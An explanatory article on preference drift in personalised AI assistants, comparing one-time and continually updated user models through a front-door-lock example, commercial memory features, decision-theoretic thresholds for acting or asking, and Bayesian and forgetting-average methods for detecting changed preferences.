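# Preference drift in personalised assistants: one-time and continually updated user models

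## How an assistant stores and uses what it knows about a user

A personalised assistant is a program that adapts its answers and actions to one person. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini carry facts and preferences from earlier conversations into later ones. Some assistants also act for their users by sending messages, placing orders or operating devices in the home. These assistants rely on what they have stored about the user to decide whether to act without asking and how freely to use private information.

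An assistant's model of its user goes out of date because people change what they want. An action that a user welcomed in spring can feel intrusive in autumn, even though the assistant is behaving the same way. A designer can have the assistant learn the model once and keep it fixed, or update it for as long as the person uses the assistant. Updating can keep the model current, but the assistant must ask more questions or watch the user more closely, and it may make the wrong changes.

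### An unlocked door

Suppose a home assistant controls the front door lock and receives images from a doorbell camera. Its user has just moved in, and parcels arrive almost daily during the first month. She tells the assistant to unlock the door so that couriers can leave them in the hall, and it does this twenty times without a complaint. Six months later, while she is upstairs, the assistant unlocks the door for a courier to leave a box in the hall, as it did in the first month. She hears the lock turn and footsteps below, and is frightened.

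A *user model* is whatever an assistant stores or infers about one person and uses to choose its actions. For example, it might include the belief that a user likes her door unlocked for deliveries. *Preference drift* is a lasting change in what a user wants, not a passing mood or a difference between situations. If she now wants the door locked whoever rings, her preference has drifted, and the assistant is acting on an *outdated preference*, one that she no longer holds but that still guides its actions.

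Two of her attitudes matter most for an action like this. *Autonomy tolerance* is how willing she is to let the assistant act without asking first. *Privacy sensitivity* is how strongly she objects to actions that expose or use private information or spaces, such as a hallway. The two can vary independently. She may be happy for the assistant to reorder coffee without asking but still not want anyone in the hall, so an assistant with a single setting for how much it may do would get one of these attitudes wrong.

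*One-time personalisation*, also called static, means fitting the user model during a first period, here the first month, and then leaving it unchanged. *Continual personalisation* means revising the model during use, based on the user's answers, corrections and behaviour. *Post-action feedback* is feedback the user gives after the assistant has acted, such as a complaint that it frightened her by unlocking the door for a parcel. The assistant could also ask beforehand, and its *confirmation rate* is the share of possible actions on which it does so. At a rate of 100 per cent, it would message her about every parcel, while at zero it would unlock the door without asking. Deciding when a question is worth the interruption is a problem for decision theory.

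In psychology, "theory of mind" means the ability to attribute wishes and beliefs to others. Some research on assistants borrows the term and uses *theory-of-mind updating* to mean inferring a user's hidden preferences from behaviour and feedback, then revising the inference as evidence arrives. The term refers only to this procedure and does not imply that the assistant understands the user.

### Four explanations of one complaint

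The assistant's log now contains twenty unlockings without an objection, followed by one that she objected to. Preference drift would produce that log. Perhaps there was a burglary in the street, and she has wanted the door locked ever since. If so, she would object again next week to the same courier at the same hour, and the assistant should replace the old entry.

But she may have wanted the same thing all along, which was for the assistant to unlock the door for deliveries but not for strangers. Suppose the caller this time was a man with leaflets. No such visitors came in the first month, so the assistant never learned the second half of the rule. It should then add that condition. If it instead took the complaint as a change of mind and kept the door locked for everyone, her parcels would be left outside. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point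 about computer work, where the same user may want different amounts of help across tasks and situations.

Her reactions also vary from day to day. A noise might startle her because she slept badly, but the same noise will not bother her tomorrow. The assistant should change nothing in response to this kind of variation. If it revised its user model after every mood, it would lock the door on Tuesday and unlock it on Thursday, and she could no longer predict what it would do.

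The assistant may instead have misread her at the start. Perhaps she never liked strangers in the hall and put up with them only because the furniture was coming, while the assistant took her silence as approval. In that case, her preferences haven't changed, but correcting this one entry isn't enough, because everything else the assistant inferred from her silence that month is now doubtful too.

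The assistant cannot tell these cases apart from one complaint. Another delivery under the same conditions would help, as would a visit from a stranger, but either could cause a second fright. Asking "Should I keep the door locked for everyone, or only for people I don't recognise?" would distinguish a new preference from a missing condition, though an answer given in a bad moment would reflect the user's mood at the time. Researchers who study people have the same difficulty, because two differing measurements are not by themselves evidence of drift.

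### Where the belief sits and what it takes to change it

How easily an assistant can correct a belief about a user depends partly on how it stores that belief. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, describes the main techniques. Four forms of storage matter here.

The simplest way to store what an assistant knows about a user is a written profile, a few lines of text or account settings that the program sends to the language model with each request. One line might be "Unlock the door for couriers." An edit to the line takes effect from the next request, but it is hard to notice when the line needs editing. The profile also tends to omit the circumstances in which the user spoke, for example that they were moving house and expecting furniture, which would have been a sign that the wish might lapse.

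An assistant can instead keep past chats, or notes on them, and look up the relevant ones when a request comes in. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. As Sampson and Bogen explain, the search can compare meanings instead of matching keywords. Such a search may well return an outdated preference along with the one that replaced it, since "let the couriers in" and "keep the door locked" are both about the door. The program must therefore delete the old note when it adds the new one, or date its notes and follow the later one when two conflict.

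Coco, an experimental assistant that Shao and colleagues built at NVIDIA and Stanford, runs on a desktop computer, watches the screen and offers help unasked. It periodically writes general statements about the user and links each one to the observations that support it. When it derives a new statement, it retrieves the most similar existing ones, then either adds the new one or revises an old one. When it revises a statement, it also updates the list of supporting observations.

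A third form is a numerical estimate. The home assistant might track the share of unlockings that passed without complaint, and keep unlocking the door while this share is above 90 per cent. After twenty deliveries without complaint, the share is 100 per cent. One complaint lowers it to 20 out of 21, or 95 per cent, and a second lowers it to 91 per cent, so the assistant keeps unlocking the door until a third complaint lowers it to 87 per cent. This estimate changes with every delivery, so the personalisation is continual by definition, but the woman still has to be frightened three times before the assistant stops. Better methods give recent evidence more weight. Real systems often compress a user's behaviour into a long string of numbers, in which no single number represents her preference about the door. The program can update such a profile with little computation, but Sampson and Bogen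 point out that even developers struggle to determine which characteristics it captures, let alone give the user control over them.

Finally, an assistant can store what it believes about a user in the language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Sampson and Bogen write that developers mostly use this technique for groups of users or fields of work, but they consider training on a single account's history conceivable. One version of Coco does something close to this, using a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to train a small set of additional weights on the user's acceptances and rejections. Revising this kind of user model takes new examples and more training, and the user can't correct it by deleting a line of text. A second version of Coco uses the same feedback to rewrite a list of written rules, which it adds to the model's instructions.

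Shao and colleagues tried Coco with ten people for a week. Its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the assistant interrupts needlessly or misses a moment when help was welcome, rose from 0.199 to 0.515. A week is too short for much drift, so the gain mostly reflects how well Coco initially learned about its users.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep

The large commercial assistants combine these forms. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, a list of saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Anthropic has Claude write short topic files about the user's role, projects and working style, and about the people in her life. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude leaves out health, religion,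 politics and similar subjects unless the user switches them on, and always leaves out a few, such as immigration status and financial account numbers. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) gives a broader list of chats, chat summaries, "personalised insights" and information from connected services, which can include Search and YouTube history.

Much of this happens without the user asking. Google announced in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* that Gemini would use past chats by default and offer temporary chats that don't affect later ones. Claude's memory is also on by default for individual subscribers, and since August 2026 it has covered Cowork, the Anthropic product that carries out whole tasks for the user. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Cowork drafts an update for the user's manager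 based on what it remembers of the manager's preferred style. A remark in a chat can therefore shape work the user delegates months later. This is useful while the remark remains true, but if a preference has changed, the assistant may act on the outdated one.

Users can correct all three assistants, but one correction may not reach every copy of the information. In ChatGPT, they can edit the memory summary or say in a chat that something is out of date. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces later mentions but leaves the source in place, and a saved memory remains after the chat it came from is deleted. Anthropic lets users edit or delete each topic, and the change applies to every later conversation. When a user deleted a conversation, Anthropic's older version also removed it from the summary, whereas the current version keeps the memory until the user deletes that too.

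Gemini's information about a user may also be stored in a connected app. To remove a fact that came from such an app, Google tells users to delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app, because Gemini can get the fact again from either one. A change in the app, such as a deleted email, may take days to affect Gemini. Android Authority's *Gemini 'Personal snapshot' will make it a breeze to review* (2026) describes a feature then in preparation that would show users the information Gemini has about them and let them correct it.

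Rules for expiry are rare. OpenAI's help page gives no age at which a memory expires. Anthropic refers to its general retention policies for chats and adds that a memory remains even after the conversation it came from expires. Google has the clearest rule. It deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, and users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no deletion. But this rule covers the record of past activity and depends only on age. If the woman with the door had given her instruction to Gemini and changed her mind after six months, the original chat would stay in the record for another year. The rule would also delete a chat about a lifelong allergy at the same age.

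OpenAI has addressed the ageing of saved memories more directly. Its *Dreaming* acknowledges that they "tend to go stale" and describes a background process that goes through past chats and rewrites the stored summary. In the company's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip, and ChatGPT stops recommending restaurants there. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, accuracy over time rose from 52.2 per cent in 2025 to 75.1 per cent in 2026, and adherence to the user's preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent.

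These are real improvements, but they address a problem related to preference drift rather than drift itself. A program can use a trip's end date to work out that the memory has expired, but a change of mind about the front door has no such date. OpenAI's example of a preference test is a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas and should get vegetarian ones. This measures whether ChatGPT follows a standing preference, and doesn't cover a user who has started eating meat again without mentioning it.

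### From static to continual

Few products are purely static or purely continual. They differ in what makes the user model change. The entries in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, such as "Remember that I don't own a car", are at the static end because users manage them by hand.

| Maker | User model | What leads to a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Saved info in Gemini | The user edits an entry or asks Gemini to remember something |
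| OpenAI | ChatGPT's saved memories, as launched in 2024 | A strong cue in the chat, such as "remember that…" |
| Anthropic | Claude's older memory summary | A new summary every 24 hours |
| Anthropic | Claude's current topic files | A relevant remark during a chat |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's improved memory | Continual updating of a summary, from chats and other sources |
| Shao and colleagues | Coco | The user's activity on the screen and her reaction to each offer of help |

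The methods further down the table need less work from the user to keep the model current, but they require the program to observe more of her life. Coco takes in a stream of screenshots, so its designers put effort into processing them on the user's own machine. A home assistant that worked the same way would watch who comes into the hall and how the user reacts. If she has become more sensitive about privacy, she may object to this monitoring more than to the unlocked door.

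An assistant that learns only from reactions to what it does can avoid all rejection by doing less, but then it also learns less. After one complaint, the home assistant could keep the door locked permanently and never learn that its user would have liked the next parcel indoors. Shao and colleagues saw this risk in Coco, so they have the program search its records afterwards for moments when it stayed passive and the user then got stuck, repeated the same steps or called for AI help. They count these as missed opportunities, but acknowledge that such moments show possible occasions for help and do not confirm that the user wanted any.

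A fair comparison of the two designs must therefore measure whether updating the user model reduces unwanted actions while the assistant keeps taking welcome ones, and how many questions and how much observation this requires. Counting complaints is not enough, because an assistant that does nothing receives few.

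## Theory: when it is best to act, to ask or to do nothing

An assistant that is unsure what its user wants can make a mistake by acting, asking or doing nothing. An unwanted action may frighten her, a needless question interrupts her, and if the assistant does nothing, a parcel she was waiting for may go back to the depot. Decision theory compares these risks by weighting the value of each outcome by how likely it is. Eric Horvitz applied this method to software assistants in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*, Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026) still count his paper among the field's foundations.

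### Horvitz's calculation

Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, developed his ideas using LookOut, a program that helped people arrange meetings from their email. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely she was to want her calendar. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to check.

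Horvitz begins with the choice between acting and not acting. The user either wants the action or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Each gets a utility, a number for how good it is for her. The expected utility of acting is the average utility of the two outcomes in which the program acts, weighted by the probabilities that she does and doesn't want the action. The same calculation for the other two outcomes gives the expected utility of not acting. The two are equal when the probability that she wants the action is at a threshold Horvitz calls p*, and the program should act above it.

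This threshold, p*, rises when the user is concentrating on other work, because an unwanted window then does more harm. It falls when the screen is large, because the window covers less of what she is looking at, and when she is in a hurry, because going without help then does her more harm.

Horvitz then adds the option of asking. Asking about an action the user doesn't want is usually less bad than taking it, but asking is a small nuisance when she does want the action. Asking is therefore best when the probability that she wants the action is middling. There are now two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and a higher one between asking and acting.

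### Two thresholds for one door

Four quantities are enough to work this out for the front door. Let p be the probability that the user wants the door unlocked for this courier, b the benefit if she does, h the harm if she doesn't, and a the cost to her of being asked. Suppose also that she answers truthfully and the assistant does as she says. Then the three options are worth:

- acting: pb − (1 − p)h
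- asking: pb − a
- doing nothing: 0

Asking brings the same benefit as acting, because she says yes whenever she wants the door unlocked. It avoids the expected harm, (1 − p)h, but always imposes the burden a. Acting is therefore better than asking when (1 − p)h is smaller than a, or p > 1 − a/h. Asking is better than doing nothing when pb is greater than a, or p > a/b. The assistant should ask when p is between a/b and 1 − a/h.

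This middle range disappears when a reaches bh/(b + h), where the two thresholds meet. If a is any larger, asking is never the best option, and the assistant should act when p exceeds h/(b + h), which is Horvitz's p* in these symbols.

With the illustrative values b = 1, h = 4 and a = 0.2, the assistant should act when p is above 0.95, ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.95, and otherwise do nothing. At p = 0.97, acting yields 0.97 − 0.03 × 4 = 0.85 and asking yields 0.77, so it should unlock the door. At p = 0.6, acting yields −1.0 and asking yields 0.4, so it should ask. Unlocking the door without asking would then be worse than leaving the parcel outside, even though she probably wants it in the hall.

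The upper threshold depends only on the ratio of a to h. In this example one unwanted unlocking is as bad as twenty questions, so the assistant should act without asking only if it expects fewer than one unlocking in twenty to be unwanted.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning for agents built on language models. The value of information is how much an answer is expected to improve a decision, and their agent asks only if this exceeds the penalty for asking. At p = 0.97, an answer about the door would reduce expected harm by 0.12, less than the 0.2 penalty. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies a similar standard to planning problems, where a solver computes how much worse a plan is when the agent lacks a particular fact.

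Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a fixed level, but the right level varied with the task and the penalty for asking. The formula explains why, since 1 − a/h is much higher for a diagnosis than for guessing an animal.

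Language models differ greatly in how readily they step in. *HALO* (2026) compared ten models in situations where an assistant might offer help. In one class of situations, Gemini 3.8 Flash held back in 39 per cent of its responses and Qwen3.8-27B in 0.5 per cent. Across the ten models and the two classes compared, roughly three-quarters of the decisions to hold back were acceptable, but just over half of the interventions were. This suggests the models intervene too readily, although they may have held back mainly in the easy cases.

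### How a welcome action becomes intrusive

In the first month, p was 0.97, so the assistant was right to unlock the door. The table shows how changes in the user alter the best choice, using the same illustrative scale with b = 1.

| Situation | p | h | a | Acting | Asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 0.97 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.77 | Act |
| She wants the door unlocked less often | 0.6 | 4 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.4 | Ask |
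| She hardly ever wants it unlocked | 0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | −3.5 | −0.1 | Do nothing |
| A stranger in the hall now bothers her more | 0.97 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.77 | Ask |
| The assistant is fairly sure, and she doesn't mind questions | 0.9 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Ask |
| It is equally sure, but she is tired of questions | 0.9 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Act |

Lower autonomy tolerance can make p fall. A user who would rather decide about the door herself wants the assistant to unlock it on its own less often. If p has fallen to 0.6 but a one-time user model still puts it at 0.97, the assistant keeps unlocking the door. It calculates an expected value of 0.85 per delivery, but the true expected value is −1.0, and asking would have yielded 0.4.

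When a user becomes more sensitive about privacy, the same action can become intrusive even if p doesn't change. Suppose the user now keeps confidential work papers in the hall. She wants parcels indoors as often as before, but a courier who comes in at the wrong moment does much more harm. With h at 20, the threshold for acting rises to 0.99, so the assistant should now ask at p = 0.97.

This second change is harder to detect because three unlockings in a hundred are still unwelcome and only the harm from each has grown. An assistant that tracks only the share of unlockings without a complaint would find nothing to revise. LookOut had a similar gap. It could keep learning which messages led the user to open her calendar and how long she liked to read before getting an offer of help, but its utilities came from default values or from the user's own settings. An assistant that continually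 updates only p can therefore end up with an outdated h.

The formula also leaves out a user who wanted the door unlocked but objects to not being consulted. A fixed penalty k for every unasked action would represent this objection. Acting would then be better than asking only when (1 − p)h + k is smaller than a. If k is larger than a, the assistant should ask even when certain of the answer. For some users, adding k describes low autonomy tolerance better than lowering p does.

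Drift can also go the other way. A user who has answered questions about parcels for six months may be tired of them, which raises a. *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large Scale Spoken Language Understanding* warns that a voice assistant that asks about every ambiguity can flood people with redundant questions. If a rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold for acting falls from 0.95 to 0.85, so at p = 0.9 the assistant should now unlock the door without asking, even though she trusts it no more than before and an unwanted unlocking is just as bad. The threshold for asking also rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so at p = 0.5 the assistant should now leave the parcel outside without asking.

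### Mistakes that can and cannot be undone

If the assistant reorders coffee and the user can cancel the order with one tap, h is small. At h = 0.5 and a = 0.2, the assistant should act whenever p is above 0.6. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in its method, REVOIR, which compares the value of asking first with the value of acting and being corrected if necessary.

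Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user could correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions and its total number of clarifications, including corrections, fell, while the totals for the other methods rose. In a second test, the assistant prepared meals in a simulated household for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56 per cent of new users' preferences, about 6 percentage points more than an assistant that always asked. It also satisfied more preferences than a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, with about a fifth of the questions. Real people may answer carelessly or lose patience, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name tests with real users as an important next step.

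Feedback after an action can help the assistant with the next delivery, but it can't undo harm already done, such as frightening someone or letting a courier see what is in the hall. The formula can represent such harm only as a larger h. If the assistant might let in a burglar and h is 1,000, it should act only when p is above 0.9998. No realistic delivery record could justify that much confidence, so in practice the assistant should always ask.

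The assistant might also have a safer way to help. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that a home assistant should sometimes choose an option the user can easily reverse. It could direct the courier to a locked box on the porch, which is less convenient than the hall but keeps him out of the house. This is most useful when the user can't answer a question. Horvitz similarly recommended doing less but doing it correctly. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week or month instead of guessing a date.

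### What a question costs and how long its answer lasts

The answer to a question may also help with later deliveries, which the analysis so far has not counted. *PASK* (2026) adds up the help an assistant gives over the whole period of use, subtracts a weighted penalty for unnecessary or badly timed interventions, and gives less weight to later moments. *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2007) also counts later benefits when it calculates the value of a single question. It multiplies the expected improvement per decision by the number of future decisions the answer will affect, then subtracts a penalty for asking. The longer the planning period, the more questions are worth asking at the start.

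Suppose the assistant is unsure about a standing preference, so that one answer settles every delivery. At p = 0.97, asking loses 0.2 and avoids an expected loss of 0.12 on the first parcel. If the user would silently tolerate unwanted unlockings, asking avoids an expected loss of 0.24 over two parcels, which is more than the 0.2 it loses. If she would complain after the first one, the assistant would stop then, so asking would still avoid only 0.12. An early question is therefore most valuable with users who seldom complain, whose silence the assistant is also most likely to mistake for approval.

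Preference drift limits how long an answer stays useful. Kapoor and Horvitz assume in their calculation that the user's pattern of behaviour stays the same, but they acknowledge that people acquire new habits. They therefore estimate the value of a question partly from a moving record of recent activity. When a user's wishes change often, each answer covers fewer decisions and so is worth less, but the assistant has to ask again sooner.

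Sometimes another answer from the user would teach the assistant nothing lasting. An and colleagues point out that the same probability can call for different responses, depending on its source. If an estimate of 0.6 comes from other households, a question about this user's general preference would be useful. If it comes from a long record of her own varying choices, she may have no fixed preference, and the assistant should then stop trying to find one and ask only when a mistake would matter.

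How much a question disrupts the user also depends on when and how the assistant asks it. Kapoor and Horvitz worked on BusyBody, a program that used a pop-up to ask people whether they were busy, so that it could learn when they were interruptible. The pop-up was an interruption too, and it was most disruptive when people were busy. Their method therefore estimates the user's state first and takes into account how much the question is likely to disturb her.

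A question can reveal private information too. In front of guests, a smart speaker in the kitchen might announce a courier from a fertility clinic and ask whether to let him in. Privacy sensitivity then raises a as well as h. If a is 1.2, h is 20 and p is 0.97, asking yields −0.23 and acting yields 0.37. By the formula, the assistant should let a stranger into a very private person's home rather than ask her aloud. Sending a silent message to her phone would lower a and could make asking the best option again.

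### Several residents and unstated preferences

If the woman has a flatmate who works nights and sleeps during the day, each of them needs a separate value of p. At p = 0.97 an unlocking is worth 0.85 to her, but at p = 0.3 and the same h it is worth −2.5 to her flatmate. Asking her would settle what she wants but not whether to wake him. The formula also doesn't specify how to weigh one person's benefit against another's harm.

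An and colleagues suggest that an assistant should store each resident's preferences separately from the rule for reconciling them. If it doesn't know what one resident wants, it should ask that person. If two residents disagree, it could point out the disagreement or follow a rule they have already agreed on. If it doesn't know who is at home, it might wait until it does. They have not tested this proposal for future assistants, but it would help prevent the resident whom the assistant observes most often from deciding for everyone.

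Even one person living alone may be unable to say how much harm an unwanted action would do. LookOut let users enter utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Kaur and colleagues propose newer controls, including budgets for interruptions and adjustable levels of initiative. Such settings may be hard to fill in, and they too can become outdated. It may be easier to ask a user how many needless questions she would accept to avoid one unwanted unlocking. An answer of twenty corresponds to a threshold of 0.95, and a hundred to 0.99.

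Thresholds this precise are useful only if the probabilities are accurate. In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) derive a similar threshold from the penalties for unwanted and missed help. They tested it on records of coding, writing and daily life, and used three language models to assess when help was welcome. When the estimated probabilities were poorly calibrated (they did not match how often users needed help), the threshold based on penalties alone reached an F1 score of 46.8 per cent. A threshold of 0.5 reached 80.7 per cent. The complete system reached 86.6 per cent, though it also differed in training and gave borderline cases a second, slower analysis.

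The front-door assistant has only twenty deliveries from which to estimate p. If p were 0.9, the assistant should ask before each delivery, but there would still be about a one in eight chance that all twenty unlockings were welcome.

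## Theory: updating a belief about a user who may have changed

Twenty deliveries during a user's first month in the house give a home assistant only a rough estimate of what she wants. If, six months later, she objects to the assistant unlocking the door, it has to decide how much to change that estimate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change, provided the assistant can estimate how likely different kinds of user are to object. The probabilities and costs in all the worked examples are illustrative.

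### Two kinds of user

Suppose every user is either tolerant, approving of 95 per cent of unlockings, or wary, approving of 30 per cent. After the first month, the assistant puts the probability that its user is tolerant at 0.98. Then she disapproves of an unlocking, either by saying no when the assistant asks or by complaining afterwards.

The assistant multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that a user of that type would refuse. This gives 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 for the tolerant type and 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.014 for the wary type. She must be one of the two types, so the probability that she is tolerant is now 0.049 / (0.049 + 0.014), or about 0.78. A second refusal lowers it to 0.20. The arithmetic is easier with odds. A wary user is 14 times as likely to refuse as a tolerant one, so each refusal divides the odds that she is tolerant by 14. The odds start at 49 to 1, then fall to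 3.5 to 1 after the first refusal and 1 to 4 after the second. An approval multiplies them by about 3.2.

With one-time personalisation, the belief stays at 0.98 however often she refuses. In the earlier example, a welcome unlocking is worth 1 and an unwelcome one does harm of 4, so an assistant that cannot ask should unlock the door only if the probability that she wants it unlocked is above 0.8. With updating, this probability falls from 0.94 to 0.81 after one refusal and to 0.43 after two, so the assistant unlocks the door once more after the first refusal and stops after the second. If the belief is fixed, the probability stays at 0.94 and the assistant keeps unlocking the door.

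### Allowing for a change of type

The calculation so far assumes that a user's type never changes, and over a long record this makes the assistant far too certain. If it starts with even odds and sees twenty approvals, the odds that the user is tolerant reach about ten billion to one. If eight refusals followed, the probability would still be 0.87, and only a ninth would bring it below a half. After 200 approvals, it would take 88 refusals to bring it that low. The assistant updates its user model after every delivery, but it responds to a change hardly any faster than one with a frozen model.

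The assistant can correct for this by allowing a small chance, say 1 per cent, that she has switched type since the last delivery. Before each new delivery, its belief *q* that she is tolerant becomes 0.99*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*). The belief now levels off at about 0.985, however many approvals the assistant has seen. One refusal lowers it to 0.83 and a second to 0.25, so old approvals no longer outweigh recent refusals.

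The belief also weakens when no evidence arrives. If fifty such steps pass without a delivery because she is abroad, the belief falls from 0.985 to 0.68. When she returns, that is too low for the assistant to unlock the door without asking, which is sensible because she may have changed in the meantime.

Setting the chance of change is harder. If it were 20 per cent per delivery, the belief would never rise above 0.74, so an assistant that cannot ask would never be confident enough to unlock the door. A designer could estimate this chance from how often other users change, but people also differ in how often they change.

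### Averages that forget, and alarms for sudden change

An assistant can also track the share of unlockings the user approves, without using types. Suppose she has approved 200 out of 210, or 95 per cent, and then refuses ten in a row. The plain average falls only to 200 out of 220, or 91 per cent. It would take 191 refusals in a row, including these ten, to push it below half.

A forgetting average gives recent evidence more weight. One version keeps 90 per cent of the old estimate at each delivery and adds 10 per cent of the latest result, which counts as 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Each refusal therefore multiplies the estimate by 0.9, so it falls from 0.95 to below 0.5 after seven refusals in a row and to about 0.33 after ten.

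Forgetting also adds error from noise when the user has not changed. A tolerant user still refuses one unlocking in twenty, and each refusal lowers the forgetting average from about 0.95 to 0.86. This average is only as precise as a plain average over the last 19 deliveries, however long the record is. The table compares four estimates for a user whose true approval rate is 95 per cent until she starts refusing.

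| Estimate | Typical error while nothing changes | Value after ten refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 210 deliveries | 0.015 | 0.91 |
| Keeps 98 per cent at each step | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Keeps 90 per cent at each step | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Keeps 70 per cent at each step | 0.09 | 0.03 |

No row is best for every user. An assistant needs a long memory for a user whose wishes are stable but whose moods vary, and a short one for a user whose street has just had a burglary.

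Change-point detection is meant to offer both. The assistant keeps the whole record as long as a constant approval rate could plausibly explain it. After each delivery, it tests whether a recent change would explain the record much better. A simple version uses a score that starts at 1 and never falls below it. With the two types from before, each refusal multiplies the score by 14 and each approval divides it by 3.2. When the score passes 100, the assistant concludes that the user has changed, and either starts a new record or asks her.

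Two refusals in a row bring the score to 196 and set off the alarm. A tolerant user who has not changed sets it off by chance about once in 400 deliveries, whereas a user who has turned wary sets it off within three or four deliveries on average. The method detects small changes much more slowly. If the user's approval rate falls from 95 to 85 per cent, the alarm takes more than forty deliveries on average. A forgetting average is better suited to gradual drift of this kind.

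None of these methods can by itself show why a user keeps refusing. If a week's callers all brought leaflets, the refusals would set off the alarm for a change in preference, even though the user has always wanted couriers let in and strangers kept out. To recognise this, the assistant must record who was at the door and include "couriers only" among the types it compares. Bayes' rule only weighs the explanations a designer has supplied, so if the right one is missing, the assistant will become increasingly confident in a wrong one.

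### How often to ask again

A direct question can settle the matter, but its answer lasts only until the next change. Suppose the assistant faces *T* deliveries, during which the user changes her mind *K* times. Each delivery that it handles on an outdated preference costs *e*, and each question costs *a*. If it asks every *m* deliveries, it asks *T/m* questions, which cost *Ta/m* altogether. After a change, at most *m* deliveries pass before the next question reveals it, so the errors cost at most *Kme*. The total is therefore at most:

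*Kme* + *Ta/m*

Longer intervals raise the first term and lower the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at *m* = √(*Ta/Ke*). With *T* = 1,000, *K* = 4, *e* = 1 and *a* = 0.1, the best interval is five deliveries. The loss is then at most 20 from errors and 20 from questions. Asking every time would give a loss of 100. Asking only at the start could give a loss of almost 1,000 if she changed her mind early and kept to the new preference.

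Because of the square root, the interval changes proportionally less than its inputs. If she changes her mind four times as often, the assistant should ask only twice as often. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the bound by only a quarter, so a poor estimate of *K* does little harm. The bound assumes that changes come at the worst possible times. If they come at random, the assistant discovers each one after about *m*/2 deliveries on average, and the best interval grows to seven.

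The calculation leaves out evidence the assistant gets without asking. If the user corrected every mistake immediately, each change would cause only one error, and scheduled questions would be unnecessary as long as the assistant kept acting. The calculation also covers only one preference. An assistant that checked twenty preferences on this schedule would ask an average of four questions per delivery, and the burden of each question would soon exceed 0.1. It would have to combine questions or reserve them for preferences that change often or do serious harm when outdated.

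### What an assistant cannot learn by doing nothing

Scheduled questions matter most after the assistant has stopped acting, because it then gets no approvals or refusals to learn from. An overcautious assistant can therefore stay wrong indefinitely, whereas one that acts too readily soon gets refusals that reveal its mistakes.

Allowing for a change of type doesn't solve this. Suppose the assistant stops when its belief that she is tolerant is 0.20. Without new evidence, the belief rises towards 0.5, because after long enough both types are equally likely. At 0.5, the probability that she wants the door unlocked is 0.625, still below the 0.8 needed to act, so without asking, the assistant will never unlock the door again. It needs to ask occasionally or try something less risky. Sending couriers to the locked box on the porch would at least show whether she likes help with parcels, though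 not whether she would accept a courier in the hall.

Evidence is also one-sided while the assistant is acting, because people don't voice every objection. Suppose users mention only a fifth of their objections. A tolerant user then says nothing after 99 per cent of unlockings and a wary one after 86 per cent, so each silence is only weak evidence of tolerance. Twenty silent deliveries raise even odds that the user is tolerant to about 17 to 1. An assistant that counted each silence as approval would reach ten billion to one, and would then dismiss the first real complaint as an accident.

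### From inferring goals to "theory of mind"

The assistant can also learn, without risk, from what the user does herself. If she goes downstairs and lets couriers in, this is evidence that she would welcome an unlocked door. Cognitive scientists studied this kind of inference in people before engineers applied the term "theory of mind" to machines. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) proposed that an observer models how a person with a given goal would act, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the actions.

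Their longer account, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), begins with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, and runs back the way she came. She may be moving erratically towards the same destination, have changed her mind, or have posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. The home assistant must similarly decide whether a change in a user's behaviour reflects a passing mood, preference drift or a condition it never learned.

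In three experiments, people watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged where the figures were going or predicted what they would do next. Baker and colleagues compared these judgements with models that made different assumptions about goals, including one that allowed a goal to change on the way and one that allowed intermediate goals. The results suggested that people infer goals in an approximately rational way, at least in mazes, and are flexible about what kind of goal they attribute. Baker and colleagues derived another model, which used only simple cues from movement, as an extreme case of the changing-goal model. Similarly, a forgetting average at its extreme discards the old estimate and follows the latest result.

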